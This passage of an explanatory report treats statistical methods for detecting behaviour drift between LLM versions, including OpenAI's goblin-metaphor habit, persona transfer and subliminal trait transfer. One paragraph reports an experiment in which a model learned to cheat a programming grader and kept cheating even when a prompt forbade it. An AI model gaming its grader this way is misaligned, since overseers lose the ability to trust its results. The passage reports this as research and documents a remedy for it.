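| Qwen (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 42.5, 51.3, 24.7 | 40.7, 65.0, 43.0 | 71.3, 66.0, 61.7 | 50.5, 58.3, 54.5 | 74.2, 65.5, 63.7 |
| Mistral (v0.1, v0.2, v0.3) | 50.8, 51.2, 50.0 | 49.7, 56.2, 61.3 | 68.2, 63.0, 69.5 | 52.5, 49.5, 55.3 | 73.5, 70.2, 70.6 |
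| Gemma (1, 2, 3) | 44.8, 35.2, 29.7 | 31.7, 30.3, 65.0 | 62.7, 68.3, 69.8 | 55.5, 51.2, 57.5 | 64.2, 77.8, 77.0 |

All twelve models are small, with at most 12 billion weights, and the researchers compressed each weight to four bits. Only TruthfulQA is close to its standard form. For ToxiGen and XSTest, the researchers used simple rules to derive the "right" answers from the datasets' labels. The scores provide little evidence about larger models or published results on the same tests, but they can be used to compare versions.

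The measure of drift is the change in score from one version to the next:

drift = 100 × (new version's share correct − old version's share correct)

Four families, scored on five tests over two steps from one generation to the next, give 40 changes in score. The average absolute change is 8.00 percentage points. This is higher than the median of 5.7 because four changes of more than 20 points, three of them Qwen's, make up a third of the total.

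To see how much of this could be chance, Fan and colleagues simulated families whose success rates stay the same from version to version. For each family, test and prompt, they pooled the three versions' results into one success rate, drew a random score for each version at that rate, and recalculated the average change. Across 5,000 simulations, the average change was 2.22 points, and only one simulation in a thousand exceeded 3.30. The real scores changed 3.6 times as much as the simulated average.

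The p-chart formula gives almost the same figure. With 600 answers and a rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.0 points for a score and 2.9 points for the difference between two scores. Chance differences average 0.8 of that second standard error in size, or 2.3 points. But the 600 answers are not independent, because they come from 200 questions, each asked in three wordings. If a model always answered the three wordings alike, the expected change would rise to about 3.8 points and the ratio would fall to 2.1. Giving every version the same questions reduces the expected change, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. Fan and colleagues could not tell which effect was larger, so they use the simulation as a point of comparison and claim no level of significance.

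A rerun of an unchanged model would move the scores much less than 2.22 points. The audit's software always picked the most probable next token, so little except rounding differences in the hardware could change an answer. In an Amazon study, *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B this way on 25,282 questions. The rerun turned 163 right answers wrong and 168 wrong answers right, a net change of 0.02 points. Changes of more than about a point in the audit are therefore probably real changes on those 200 questions. The simulation addresses whether they would also appear on other questions of the same kind.

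Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines. An unchanged model given fresh questions each time would also decline about half the time, so this rate suggests that newer versions were not reliably better on these tests. Only two declines exceeded ten points, both from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. One of them, a fall of 26.6 points on TruthfulQA, also accounts for a finding that newer versions are less truthful. The average change on that test was −3.1 points, but the other seven changes averaged +0.3.

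### Mistral and Qwen on TruthfulQA

A simple test of whether three versions share one success rate adds up their squared distances from the average, measured in standard errors:

X² = Σ (score − average score)² / (standard error)²

If the versions share a rate, X² exceeds 6.0 in about one test in twenty. The calculations below cautiously treat each score as if it came from only 200 independent answers.

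Mistral's scores of 50.8, 51.2 and 50.0 average 50.7%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The three-sigma limits are 40% and 61%, and X² is 0.06, so a single stable rate fits the scores closely. Qwen's scores of 42.5, 51.3 and 24.7 average 39.5%, with limits of 29% and 50%. Qwen2 is above the upper limit and Qwen2.5 is below the lower one. X² is 31, and if Qwen's rate were stable, chance would produce a value that large about once in five million tests.

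All three Mistral versions miss about half of these questions, and nothing suggests the rate has changed. This is incomplete evidence of a systemic failure on TruthfulQA. The test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a change between two versions only if the change was 14 points or more. The totals also don't show whether the versions miss the same questions. Mistral's row is the steadiest of the table's 20 rows of three scores, and even if every row had a stable rate, chance would produce one this steady almost half the time. Mistral's scores on BBQ rose by 11.6 points over the same releases, so the steadiness may not extend beyond TruthfulQA.

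An evaluator can say that the three Qwen versions do not share one rate. The 8.8-point rise from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 is 1.8 standard errors and may be chance, but the fall from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 is 5.7 standard errors. That doesn't establish a decline in the family or a lasting failure, because only Qwen2.5 has the low score. Evaluators would have to test later versions to see whether it persists.

The fall may reflect misread answers rather than a loss of truthfulness. A score of 24.7% is close to what guessing would produce, which can be a sign that the software misread the answers, as it did with GPT-4's code in 2023. The audit cut every answer off at 64 tokens. When a prompt asked for reasoning, the software took the last option letter it found, which might belong to an option the model was still discussing. Misreading on that prompt can't explain the whole fall, because if Qwen2.5 had scored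 zero on it and matched Qwen2's average on the other two prompts, its average would still have been 34%.

The compression is another possible cause. When Kübler and colleagues tested a four-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, its score fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same weights in a different program, so they suspected a bug in the first program. Running Qwen2.5 uncompressed, with a longer limit, and reading some of its answers would test both explanations.

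The same calculation for all 20 rows gives eight with an X² above 6.0, compared with one expected by chance. Of the eight, three are from Yi, three from Gemma, two from Qwen and none from Mistral. If the 600 answers behind each score were independent, 15 rows would exceed 6.0.

### Whether a family is one process

Developers changed the training data and fine-tuning between versions of the audited models, so a control chart for a whole family may not describe a single process. Three of the eight steps between versions also changed the model's size, and four changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, or the template that formats a conversation. Nobody can tell from the scores which change had which effect.

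Changes in model size alone do not explain the drift. Scores moved 7.7 points on average in the five steps that kept the size constant and 8.5 points in the other three. Mistral also kept its tokenizer and template, and its scores moved only 3.7 points, but Qwen kept both from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 and its scores moved 11.7 points. Yi's last two "generations", Yi-1.5-6B and Yi-1.5-9B, are two sizes of one release, and their scores are 8.9 points apart.

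If a family were one process, its versions should resemble each other more than they resemble other families' models. An analysis of variance can test this. It compares the spread of the four family averages with the spread that differences between versions would produce on their own:

F = 3 × (variance of the family averages) / (average variance within a family)

The F statistic compares the variation between families with the variation between versions of the same family. If models in the same family tended to score alike, F would be well above 1. With three versions in each of the four families, it would have to exceed 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. It is 1.6 for TruthfulQA, 1.3 for ToxiGen, 0.9 for XSTest, 0.6 for BBQ and 0.4 for CrowS-Pairs, so knowing a model's family did not help much to predict its score on any of the five tests. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that 55%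 of the pairs of families swapped places in the rankings from one generation to the next, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

With only twelve models, this test would miss a modest resemblance within families. It also doesn't rule out that a family passes on particular errors. Training data can carry a habit from version to version, as it did with the goblin metaphors of OpenAI's models, while average scores go up and down. An evaluator therefore has to show continuity separately for each type of error and can't assume it from a shared family name.

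### Too few versions for a baseline

*Statistical Process Control*, Mohammed's 2024 guide for health services, gives the usual advice that a Shewhart chart needs 20 to 25 baseline points. The releases in the audit were about four months apart on average, so a family would need nearly seven years to reach 20. When data are scarce, Mohammed suggests a run chart, which plots the results around their median and treats six in a row on one side as a signal. Three versions are too few to produce that signal.

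Even twenty baseline points may be too few. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) simulated p-charts with 300 trials per sample and a 5% failure rate. If the rate were known exactly, false alarms would be 366 samples apart on average. With 50 baseline samples, the average was 336, but it varied widely between users' baselines, with a standard deviation of 128. The charts became dependable with about 1,000 baseline samples. No model family will ever have 1,000 versions, but an evaluator who tests one version daily can collect 25 baseline points in a month.

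Three scores also give a very poor estimate of how much versions vary. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the measured one. With 20 versions, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 1.5 times.

### Variation within and between versions

A hierarchical model treats the versions of a family as related but not identical. In its simplest form:

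failures of version v ~ Binomial(n, pᵥ)

log(pᵥ / (1 − pᵥ)) = μ + uᵥ, where uᵥ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Each version has its own failure rate pᵥ. On a logarithmic scale that keeps rates between 0 and 100%, the family's average is μ and each version differs from it by uᵥ. The standard deviation τ measures how much versions differ. Asking more questions reduces the uncertainty about each pᵥ but does not reduce τ.

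A rough version of the calculation works directly in percentage points. On TruthfulQA, the scores within a family have an average variance of 69. Sampling 200 questions accounts for about 12 of this, so τ² is about 57 and τ is 7.6 points. If each version answers its own sample of questions, the standard error of a family's average over k versions is:

√((τ² + sampling variance) / k)

| Versions tested | Questions per version | Standard error of the family average |
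|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4.4 points |
| 12 | 200 | 2.4 points |

Asking ten times as many questions would barely improve the estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three versions. Statisticians call planning how many questions and versions to test a decision study. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses one to work out how many models and prompting methods an evaluator must average over to get a stable estimate of the errors they share.

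On the same figures, if Mistral's versions vary as much as those of the four families do on average, the next one should score between 28% and 73% on TruthfulQA, with 95% confidence. Mistral's three scores are nearly equal, which suggests a much narrower range. The narrower range may be right, since Qwen's scores moved three times as much as Mistral's across the five tests, and the assumption that all families vary alike is doubtful. But with only three versions per family, the forecast depends heavily on that assumption. A Bayesian model has a similar weakness, because it needs a prior (a starting assumption about τ), and with so few versions the prior strongly affects the result.

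Larger statistical models of this kind add terms for the question, the prompt and the language. *DEPART* (2026) fits one to accuracy scores for every combination of model, test and language, and estimates a separate standard deviation for each source of variation. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers rated the same texts on several qualities, and differences between the texts explained only 34% of the variation in the ratings. Another 33% came from some providers' models rating consistently higher than others, and the rest came from models disagreeing about particular texts.

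### The Laney chart

Laney (2006), in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, argues that p-charts often raise too many false alarms because the underlying rate itself varies from sample to sample. Laney's p′-chart measures this extra variation and widens the limits to match. It first converts each result to standard errors from the average:

zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ)

It then takes the average gap between successive z values, ignoring the sign, and divides it by 1.128, which turns an average gap into a standard deviation:

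σz = (average gap) / 1.128

limits = p̄ ± 3σz√(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ)

If σz is 1, this is an ordinary p-chart. A value above 1 means the rate varies more than expected by chance, and a value below 1 means it varies less.

The method suits very large samples. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* describes a circuit-board factory that inspected between 200,000 and 400,000 strips a day. Its p-chart put 23 of 25 days outside the limits, but engineers found no special cause. With so many strips, the formula allowed for almost no variation, so ordinary differences between days looked like faults. A company that grades a large share of its chatbot's daily answers could have the same problem. But the p′-chart needs even more baseline data, about 5,000 samples in the simulations, because it has to estimate σz as well as the average. It can also set poor limits when sample sizes differ widely. *Monitoring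 proportions with two components of common cause variation* (2021) tries to overcome this problem with a different method.

The method fails with only three model versions. Laney points out that when all samples are the same size, the limits depend only on the gaps between successive results. Qwen's gaps on TruthfulQA were 8.8 and 26.6 points, which set the limits at 0% and 87%, so almost any future version would pass. Mistral's gaps were 0.4 and 1.2 points, which set the limits at 48.5% and 52.8%. A Mistral version that scored 54% would set off an alarm, although sampling alone can easily move a score by that much.

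A deeper objection to using the chart across versions is that it treats all the usual variation between samples as common cause. If the samples are versions, that variation is the drift the evaluator is trying to detect.

### Comparing the same questions

With only two versions to compare, an evaluator can ask both the same questions and look at the ones where they differ. Let b be the number of questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, and c the number that went the other way. As with GPT-4's medical exam answers, b and c should be about equal if the two versions are equally good. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures the imbalance:

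(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When few answers change, an exact calculation treats each change as a coin toss.

In an invented example, an old version gets 100 of 200 questions right and a new one gets 88. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the scores are only 1.2 standard errors apart. The table shows two ways the same scores could arise.

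| | 20 answers changed | 60 answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 84 | 64 |
| Old right, new wrong (b) | 16 | 36 |
| Old wrong, new right (c) | 4 | 24 |
| Both versions wrong | 96 | 76 |
| McNemar's statistic | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Chance of a decline at least this large if the versions are equally good | 0.6% | 8% |

The decline is hard to dismiss if 20 answers changed, but it could well be chance if 60 did, because so many answers switched in both directions.

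Kübler and colleagues recommend this test for checking whether a faster or compressed model has got worse. The standard error of the change in score is roughly √(share of answers that changed / number of questions). To detect a four-point drop with 80% power, a paired test needs about 490 questions if 10% of answers change and 1,470 if 30% do. With two separate samples and scores near 50%, each sample would need about 2,450 questions.

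One of their results shows both the strength of McNemar's test and a way to misuse it. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with eight-bit weights lost 17 answers and gained 4 on 1,192 hard science questions. The drop of 1.1 points is only 0.6 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples. McNemar's statistic, however, is 8.0, and the exact chance of a result at least this bad is 0.4% if the eight-bit weights made no real difference. But this was the worst result from six benchmarks, and allowing for that selection raises the chance to 1.4%. Across all six, the model lost 577 answers and gained 549, a difference well within chance. An evaluator should decide beforehand whether to look for a decline on average or on any single benchmark.

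The number of changed answers does not by itself show whether a model got worse. Another compressed version of the same model changed 8.7% of the answers, but it lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106. A third changed 9.0%, losing 1,241 correct answers and gaining 1,042, so only this version had clearly got worse.

Nobody can apply McNemar's test to the Moving Target audit because Fan and colleagues stored only the totals. Mistral's two TruthfulQA scores, 50.8% and 51.2%, could reflect anything from almost no changed answers to 98% changed. The researchers have since updated their software to save every answer.

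Small changes in a model's total score can hide large changes on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 exam questions to Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3 ten times each. The score rose only from 44.9% to 47.7%, but by Cacioli's criterion, 306 questions had reliably improved and 254 had reliably got worse. The criterion is lenient, since it requires a difference of only two right answers in ten, which would occur by chance in half of all comparisons on a question that a model gets right half the time. Even so, the median shift among these 560 questions was nine answers in ten, far beyond chance. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher total might have ended up with a worse tool.

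### Which baseline to keep after a release

After each release, an evaluator must decide whether to keep comparing new versions with the old baseline or make the latest version the new baseline. Suppose a ten-point change in a score, about two standard errors by a cautious estimate, triggers an alarm. Three rows from the audit show how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Scores, oldest version first | Latest version against the oldest | Latest version against the one before |
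|---|---|---|
| Gemma on TruthfulQA: 44.8, 35.2, 29.7 | −15.1 | −5.5 |
| Qwen on BBQ: 40.7, 65.0, 43.0 | +2.3 | −22.0 |
| Yi on XSTest: 51.6, 65.2, 74.7 | +23.1 | +9.5 |

Gemma's score fell by 9.6 points and then by 5.5. An evaluator who reset the baseline at each release would never get an alarm, but comparing against the original baseline shows the full 15-point drop. For Qwen, the original baseline hides a drop, because Qwen2.5 lost everything Qwen2 had gained and scored about the same as Qwen1.5. Yi's rise would keep setting off alarms against the original baseline, although its developer presumably wanted it.

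Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same choice for regulators. Their "Baseline" rule compares each update with the first approved model, while their "Reset" rule compares it with the current one. An update passes if it is better on at least one measure and not worse on any other by more than a set margin. With a margin of two points, the Reset rule could let a diagnostic program lose two points of sensitivity at every update if it gained a little on another measure. After ten such updates, it would be 20 points worse at finding the disease. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

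In Feng and colleagues' simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not limit the errors accumulated over many updates. The risk of a mistake grows with each update, as it does with each of Marginlab's repeated tests. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. The researchers also designed rules that limit the total number of bad approvals. These rules limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

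An evaluator can keep both comparisons, since they use the same test results. Deciding what an alarm means is harder. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that someone who knows the process has to separate changes that need action from changes that the new limits should account for. Before a model release, the developer could write down which scores it expects to change and in which direction. An expected rise in Yi's refusal score would then be a reason to update the baseline, while an unexpected fall in truthfulness would be a reason to investigate.

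A fixed requirement removes the need to choose a baseline. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies set their own conditions, such as a 95% pass rate on database code, and refuse any update that misses them. This kind of specification limit can't reveal a decline if the pass rate stays above 95%, so it works best alongside the two comparisons.

Telling systemic failures from one-off errors also takes more trials than Chishti and colleagues used. They ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models and acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. When code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, they took it as a sign of a silent change in Anthropic's systems. Ordinary variation could explain this just as well, because a model that fails one time in five will pass five runs in a row 33% of the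 time. To show with 95% confidence that a pass rate is above 95%, an evaluator needs 59 passes with no failures.

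## Goblin metaphors from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

Average scores can hide a habit that passes from one model version to the next. In the best-documented example, a harmless one, OpenAI's GPT-5 models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came from training, unlike the Claude faults of 2025 and 2026, which lay outside the weights.

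In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the investigation. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

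GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in goblin mentions, which both users and staff noticed. The rise was steepest among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's several personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to about 40 times as many. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, whether or not OpenAI counted GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers.

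Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first rise. With equal traffic before and after the launch, even counts as small as 12 goblins before and 33 after would differ by more than three standard errors, as would 84 gremlins before and 128 after. ChatGPT's traffic must have included far more mentions than that. But a real rise in mentions can also come from something other than a change in the model, such as a change in what people use it for.

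### Splitting the mentions by personality

The first real clue came from stratification, which means dividing results by setting and working out a rate for each. OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. All the other settings together produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions. The ratio of mentions per response is therefore:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

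A response under Nerdy contained, on average, 78 times as many goblins as a response elsewhere.

With a gap that wide, the overall rate depends heavily on how many people choose Nerdy. If Nerdy's share of responses grew from 1% to 2.5% and the models behaved the same in every setting, goblin mentions across ChatGPT would still rise by 65%. The 175% rise after GPT-5.1 was measured across all of ChatGPT, so part of it could have come from more use of Nerdy. An evaluator can avoid this problem by charting each setting separately, or by giving each setting the same weight in every version's overall rate.

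OpenAI reasoned that if the goblin metaphors came from an internet trend, they would have appeared more evenly across the personality settings. That is fair, but their concentration in the Nerdy setting has at least three possible explanations. People who choose that setting may talk more about fantasy games. Its system prompt, which described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", may lead any model to use such metaphors. Or training may have taught the model to use them when given that prompt.

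Asking one model the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove the effect of the users. Asking GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same questions with the same Nerdy prompt would show how much of the rise came from the model. The size of the increase between those versions, 40-fold, suggests that most of it came from the model, since the users and the prompt's wording are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months.

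### From reward to training data

OpenAI suspected that the goblin metaphors came from the part of its training that teaches models to follow a personality. This part uses reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

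OpenAI then tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. It applied the reward only when the prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the prompt was absent. The company concluded that the behavior had transferred.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can strengthen such a habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
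3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate model answers.
5. The model trained on those examples uses the word more readily still.

An invented example shows how quickly a mild preference can build up. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and the process that selects training examples doubles the odds that such an answer is included. If the next model copies its examples faithfully, 2% of its answers will mention goblins. After four rounds, the figure is about 14%. If the developer then removes the preference but keeps the old examples, the rate stays at 14%. To lower it, the developer also has to remove the goblins from the data.

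This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.5. Its training started before OpenAI had found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

OpenAI could only mask GPT-5.5's habit of using goblin metaphors in Codex, by adding an instruction. The instruction, quoted by Willison (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's question. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a product built on GPT-5.5 without the instruction could show the same habit. An evaluator should therefore still count the habit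 as a property of the version.

### How strong the causal evidence is

OpenAI's explanation is plausible and its parts fit together, but none of its evidence comes from a controlled experiment.

The reward audit compared answers to the same task, which rules out the explanation that some tasks lead to both more goblins and higher scores. It doesn't prove that the reward favoured the word itself, because the reward was meant to favour playful answers, and those are more likely to contain a goblin. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again. If the scores stayed the same, "goblin" would have been rewarded only because it appears in playful answers.

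The 76.2% is also hard to judge without the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 in favour. A reward with no preference would reach 16 or more about 1.3% of the time, so this result would be fairly good evidence of a preference if OpenAI had chosen the reward in advance. But OpenAI picked it out because it stood out from others. If OpenAI had compared ten rewards with no preference, at least one would do this well by luck about 12% of the time. With several hundred datasets, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

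Transfer would produce the parallel rise with and without the prompt, but a shared cause, such as goblins in the fine-tuning examples, could produce it too. The rise outside Nerdy is also small in absolute terms, so measuring it takes many answers. Suppose the rate under Nerdy goes from 1% to 4%, and the rates elsewhere are 78 times lower, going from 0.013% to 0.051%. Detecting the rise under Nerdy with 80% power takes about 420 answers before and 420 after. Detecting the rise elsewhere with the same power takes about 34,000 before and 34,000 after.

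The fall in mentions after OpenAI withdrew Nerdy is weak evidence of where the goblin habit came from. Nerdy supplied two thirds of the goblins, so withdrawing it would remove most of them whatever had taught the model to use them. If former Nerdy users then got answers like everybody else's, mentions would fall by 66%. The goblins in GPT-5.5 are more informative, because they show that the habit no longer depended on the personality. But they could have come from any source of goblins in the training data, including one unrelated to Nerdy.

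A better experiment would train copies of the same model in four ways, with or without the Nerdy reward and with or without creature words in the fine-tuning examples. Each combination would need several training runs, because even a thousand answers from one run show only how that run turned out. The evaluator would then count mentions of goblins in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. If they became common whenever the reward was used, even when the examples had no creature words, the habit must have transferred during reinforcement learning. If they became common only when the examples contained creature words, the reuse of data would be the main cause.

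Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, did something similar with small open models. They generated thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins and fine-tuned the models on them under various system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They measured how often each model mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under others. The table gives averages over three persona prompts.

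| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Persona training alone hardly spread the habit to other settings. After the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised mentions outside the persona from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues explain this by a default persona that all contexts share. Training that changes the default affects every setting, while the effects of training under a very different persona tend to stay within that persona.

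This fits the later steps of OpenAI's loop better than the first. A goblin habit learned only under Nerdy might have stayed there until some of the answers became general training examples. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning on answers that always contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's habit began with a reward for answers that only sometimes did. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a prompt that described an expert programmer and trained a model on programming problems whose grader it could cheat. The model cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt, 42% with no system prompt and 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Behavior rewarded in one setting can therefore spread well beyond it, as OpenAI believes the goblin habit did.

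Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy. During training, they penalised the model for departing from its original answers when it had no system prompt. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all the prompts they tested, and the model kept most of its gains in solving problems honestly.

### Subliminal learning

Anyone can search training data for mentions of goblins, but a trait can also pass between related models through data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2026) called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it tended to share the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that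 the teacher and student had to share a base model, the model from which both were made.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, University of Zurich, 2026) repeated the animal experiment and extended it. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, 10,000 of which were used for training. A control student was trained on lists from a model with no added preference. The effect appeared again in the small Qwen model that Cloud and colleagues had used, and it could be very large. When the teacher's preference was for Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

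Inspecting the lists would not have revealed the preference. A statistical classifier scored 0.53 at telling a teacher's lists from the control lists, where guessing would score 0.50. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that favored those animals.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student model trained with Qwen's usual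 prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given that prompt, but in only about 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. The Zurich replication also used LoRA, so it can't rule out this explanation. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

An experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a closer parallel to the Nerdy reward. The student model trained only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden preference only scored them, yet the student still picked up the preference. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the differences between this judge's scores and an ordinary judge's. They detected no transfer from a judge built on a different model.

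The word "goblin" appeared openly in GPT-5.5's training data, which is enough to explain how it spread, so none of this shows that it spread subliminally. But the experiments give a reason to doubt that filtering out a word always removes the trait, because examples without the word may also carry it. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is small if OpenAI trains all of its models' weights. Counting how often the next version uses the word would show more directly than any inspection of the data whether the trait is gone.

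### Missing base rates

OpenAI published relative increases without base rates, so nobody outside the company can draw a p-chart of goblin mentions. A rise of 175% means the new rate is 2.75 times the old one, but the old rate is unknown. The table assumes samples of 10,000 responses and shows how much the chart would depend on the old rate.

| Rate before GPT-5.1 | Mentions expected before | Upper control limit | Mentions expected after a 175% rise |
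|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 19.5 | 27.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 130 | 275 |

At the lowest rate, the new version would usually stay inside the limits, and an evaluator with 10,000 responses would see nothing unusual. At the highest rate, it would be far outside them. Users would find a creature in one of every 3,600 answers a curiosity, but one in every 36 would be a nuisance in a tool they use all day. Without base rates, outsiders also can't set a specification limit and check GPT-5.5 against it.

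OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, so outsiders could measure how often goblins appear by running the same programming tasks on GPT-5.5 with and without the instruction. If goblins appeared in 2% of answers without it and 0.2% with it, about 530 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Patterns chosen after somebody noticed them

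A second weakness is that the researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" before anyone counted them. A chatbot uses tens of thousands of words, and after every release some of them will become more common by chance. If an evaluator checks 20,000 words whose underlying rates have not changed, about 27 will cross an upper three-sigma limit. If someone notices one of these words and then calculates its rate from the same conversations, the result will look far more convincing than it is. The measured rise will also tend to be too large, because a word attracts attention when its count is highest.

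Evaluators can guard against such false alarms by finding the pattern in one set of data and testing it in another. Before collecting the new responses, they write down the word, the setting and the smallest increase that would matter. Of the 27 words that crossed the limit by luck, an average of only 0.04 would cross it again in a new sample of the same size. Evaluators need to specify the increase because a company with ChatGPT's traffic will find a statistically significant change in almost every word.

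By this standard, the evidence for the goblins improved over time. The 175% rise has the weakness just described, at least if the conversations that prompted the check were among those counted. But the November investigation had singled out both words before GPT-5.4 appeared, so the second rise was a test on fresh data, even if nobody planned it as one. OpenAI added raccoons and pigeons to the list only after searching GPT-5.5's training data, so they would need a new test, and the frogs show why each word is worth checking.

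In August 2026, ChatGPT seemed to acquire another habit, swearing more often. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reports that its writer, Graham Barlow, was surprised by a swear word in a chat about a television series. Colleagues had noticed the same thing, and a quick search found two Reddit threads about it. That makes the pattern worth testing, but people who search for others with the same experience will usually find some. Barlow had also written "God damn" earlier in the conversation, which may have encouraged the model. A proper test would use new conversations, with the user swearing mildly in half of them, and would give the same messages to the previous version if it was still available. If strong swearing had risen from 0.1% of answers to 1%, about 1,060 answers from each version would probably be enough to detect the increase.

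### The habit in later versions

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's fix worked. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's everyday model until 6 August 2026, when two GPT-5.6 models replaced it. No one, including OpenAI, appears to have published a count of how often GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models mention goblins. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the habit is gone, because the joke has grown old and an instruction like the one in Codex could be hiding the habit.

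A count would not be expensive. If GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins without good reason in one answer out of 1,000, then finding no such mentions in 3,000 answers from a later version would show, with 95% confidence, that the later version's rate was lower. The evaluator would have to check which version gave the answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August release of GPT-5.6 Sol went to ChatGPT, while Codex kept the July release under the same name. A goblin mention in Codex that month would therefore not show for certain how the model in ChatGPT behaved.

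## The same wrong answers from different developers' models

Counting goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models alone cannot show that the habit is specific to OpenAI. If Claude and Gemini used them just as often, the most likely source would be something all the developers share, such as text from the internet. Similarly, an error that one model family keeps making may be specific to that family or common to most current models, or the test question may be faulty, so that even a perfect answer would be marked wrong. A company that switches to another developer's model will avoid the error only if the error is specific to the first family.

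### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. This measure excludes agreement on right answers, which any two good models will have. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

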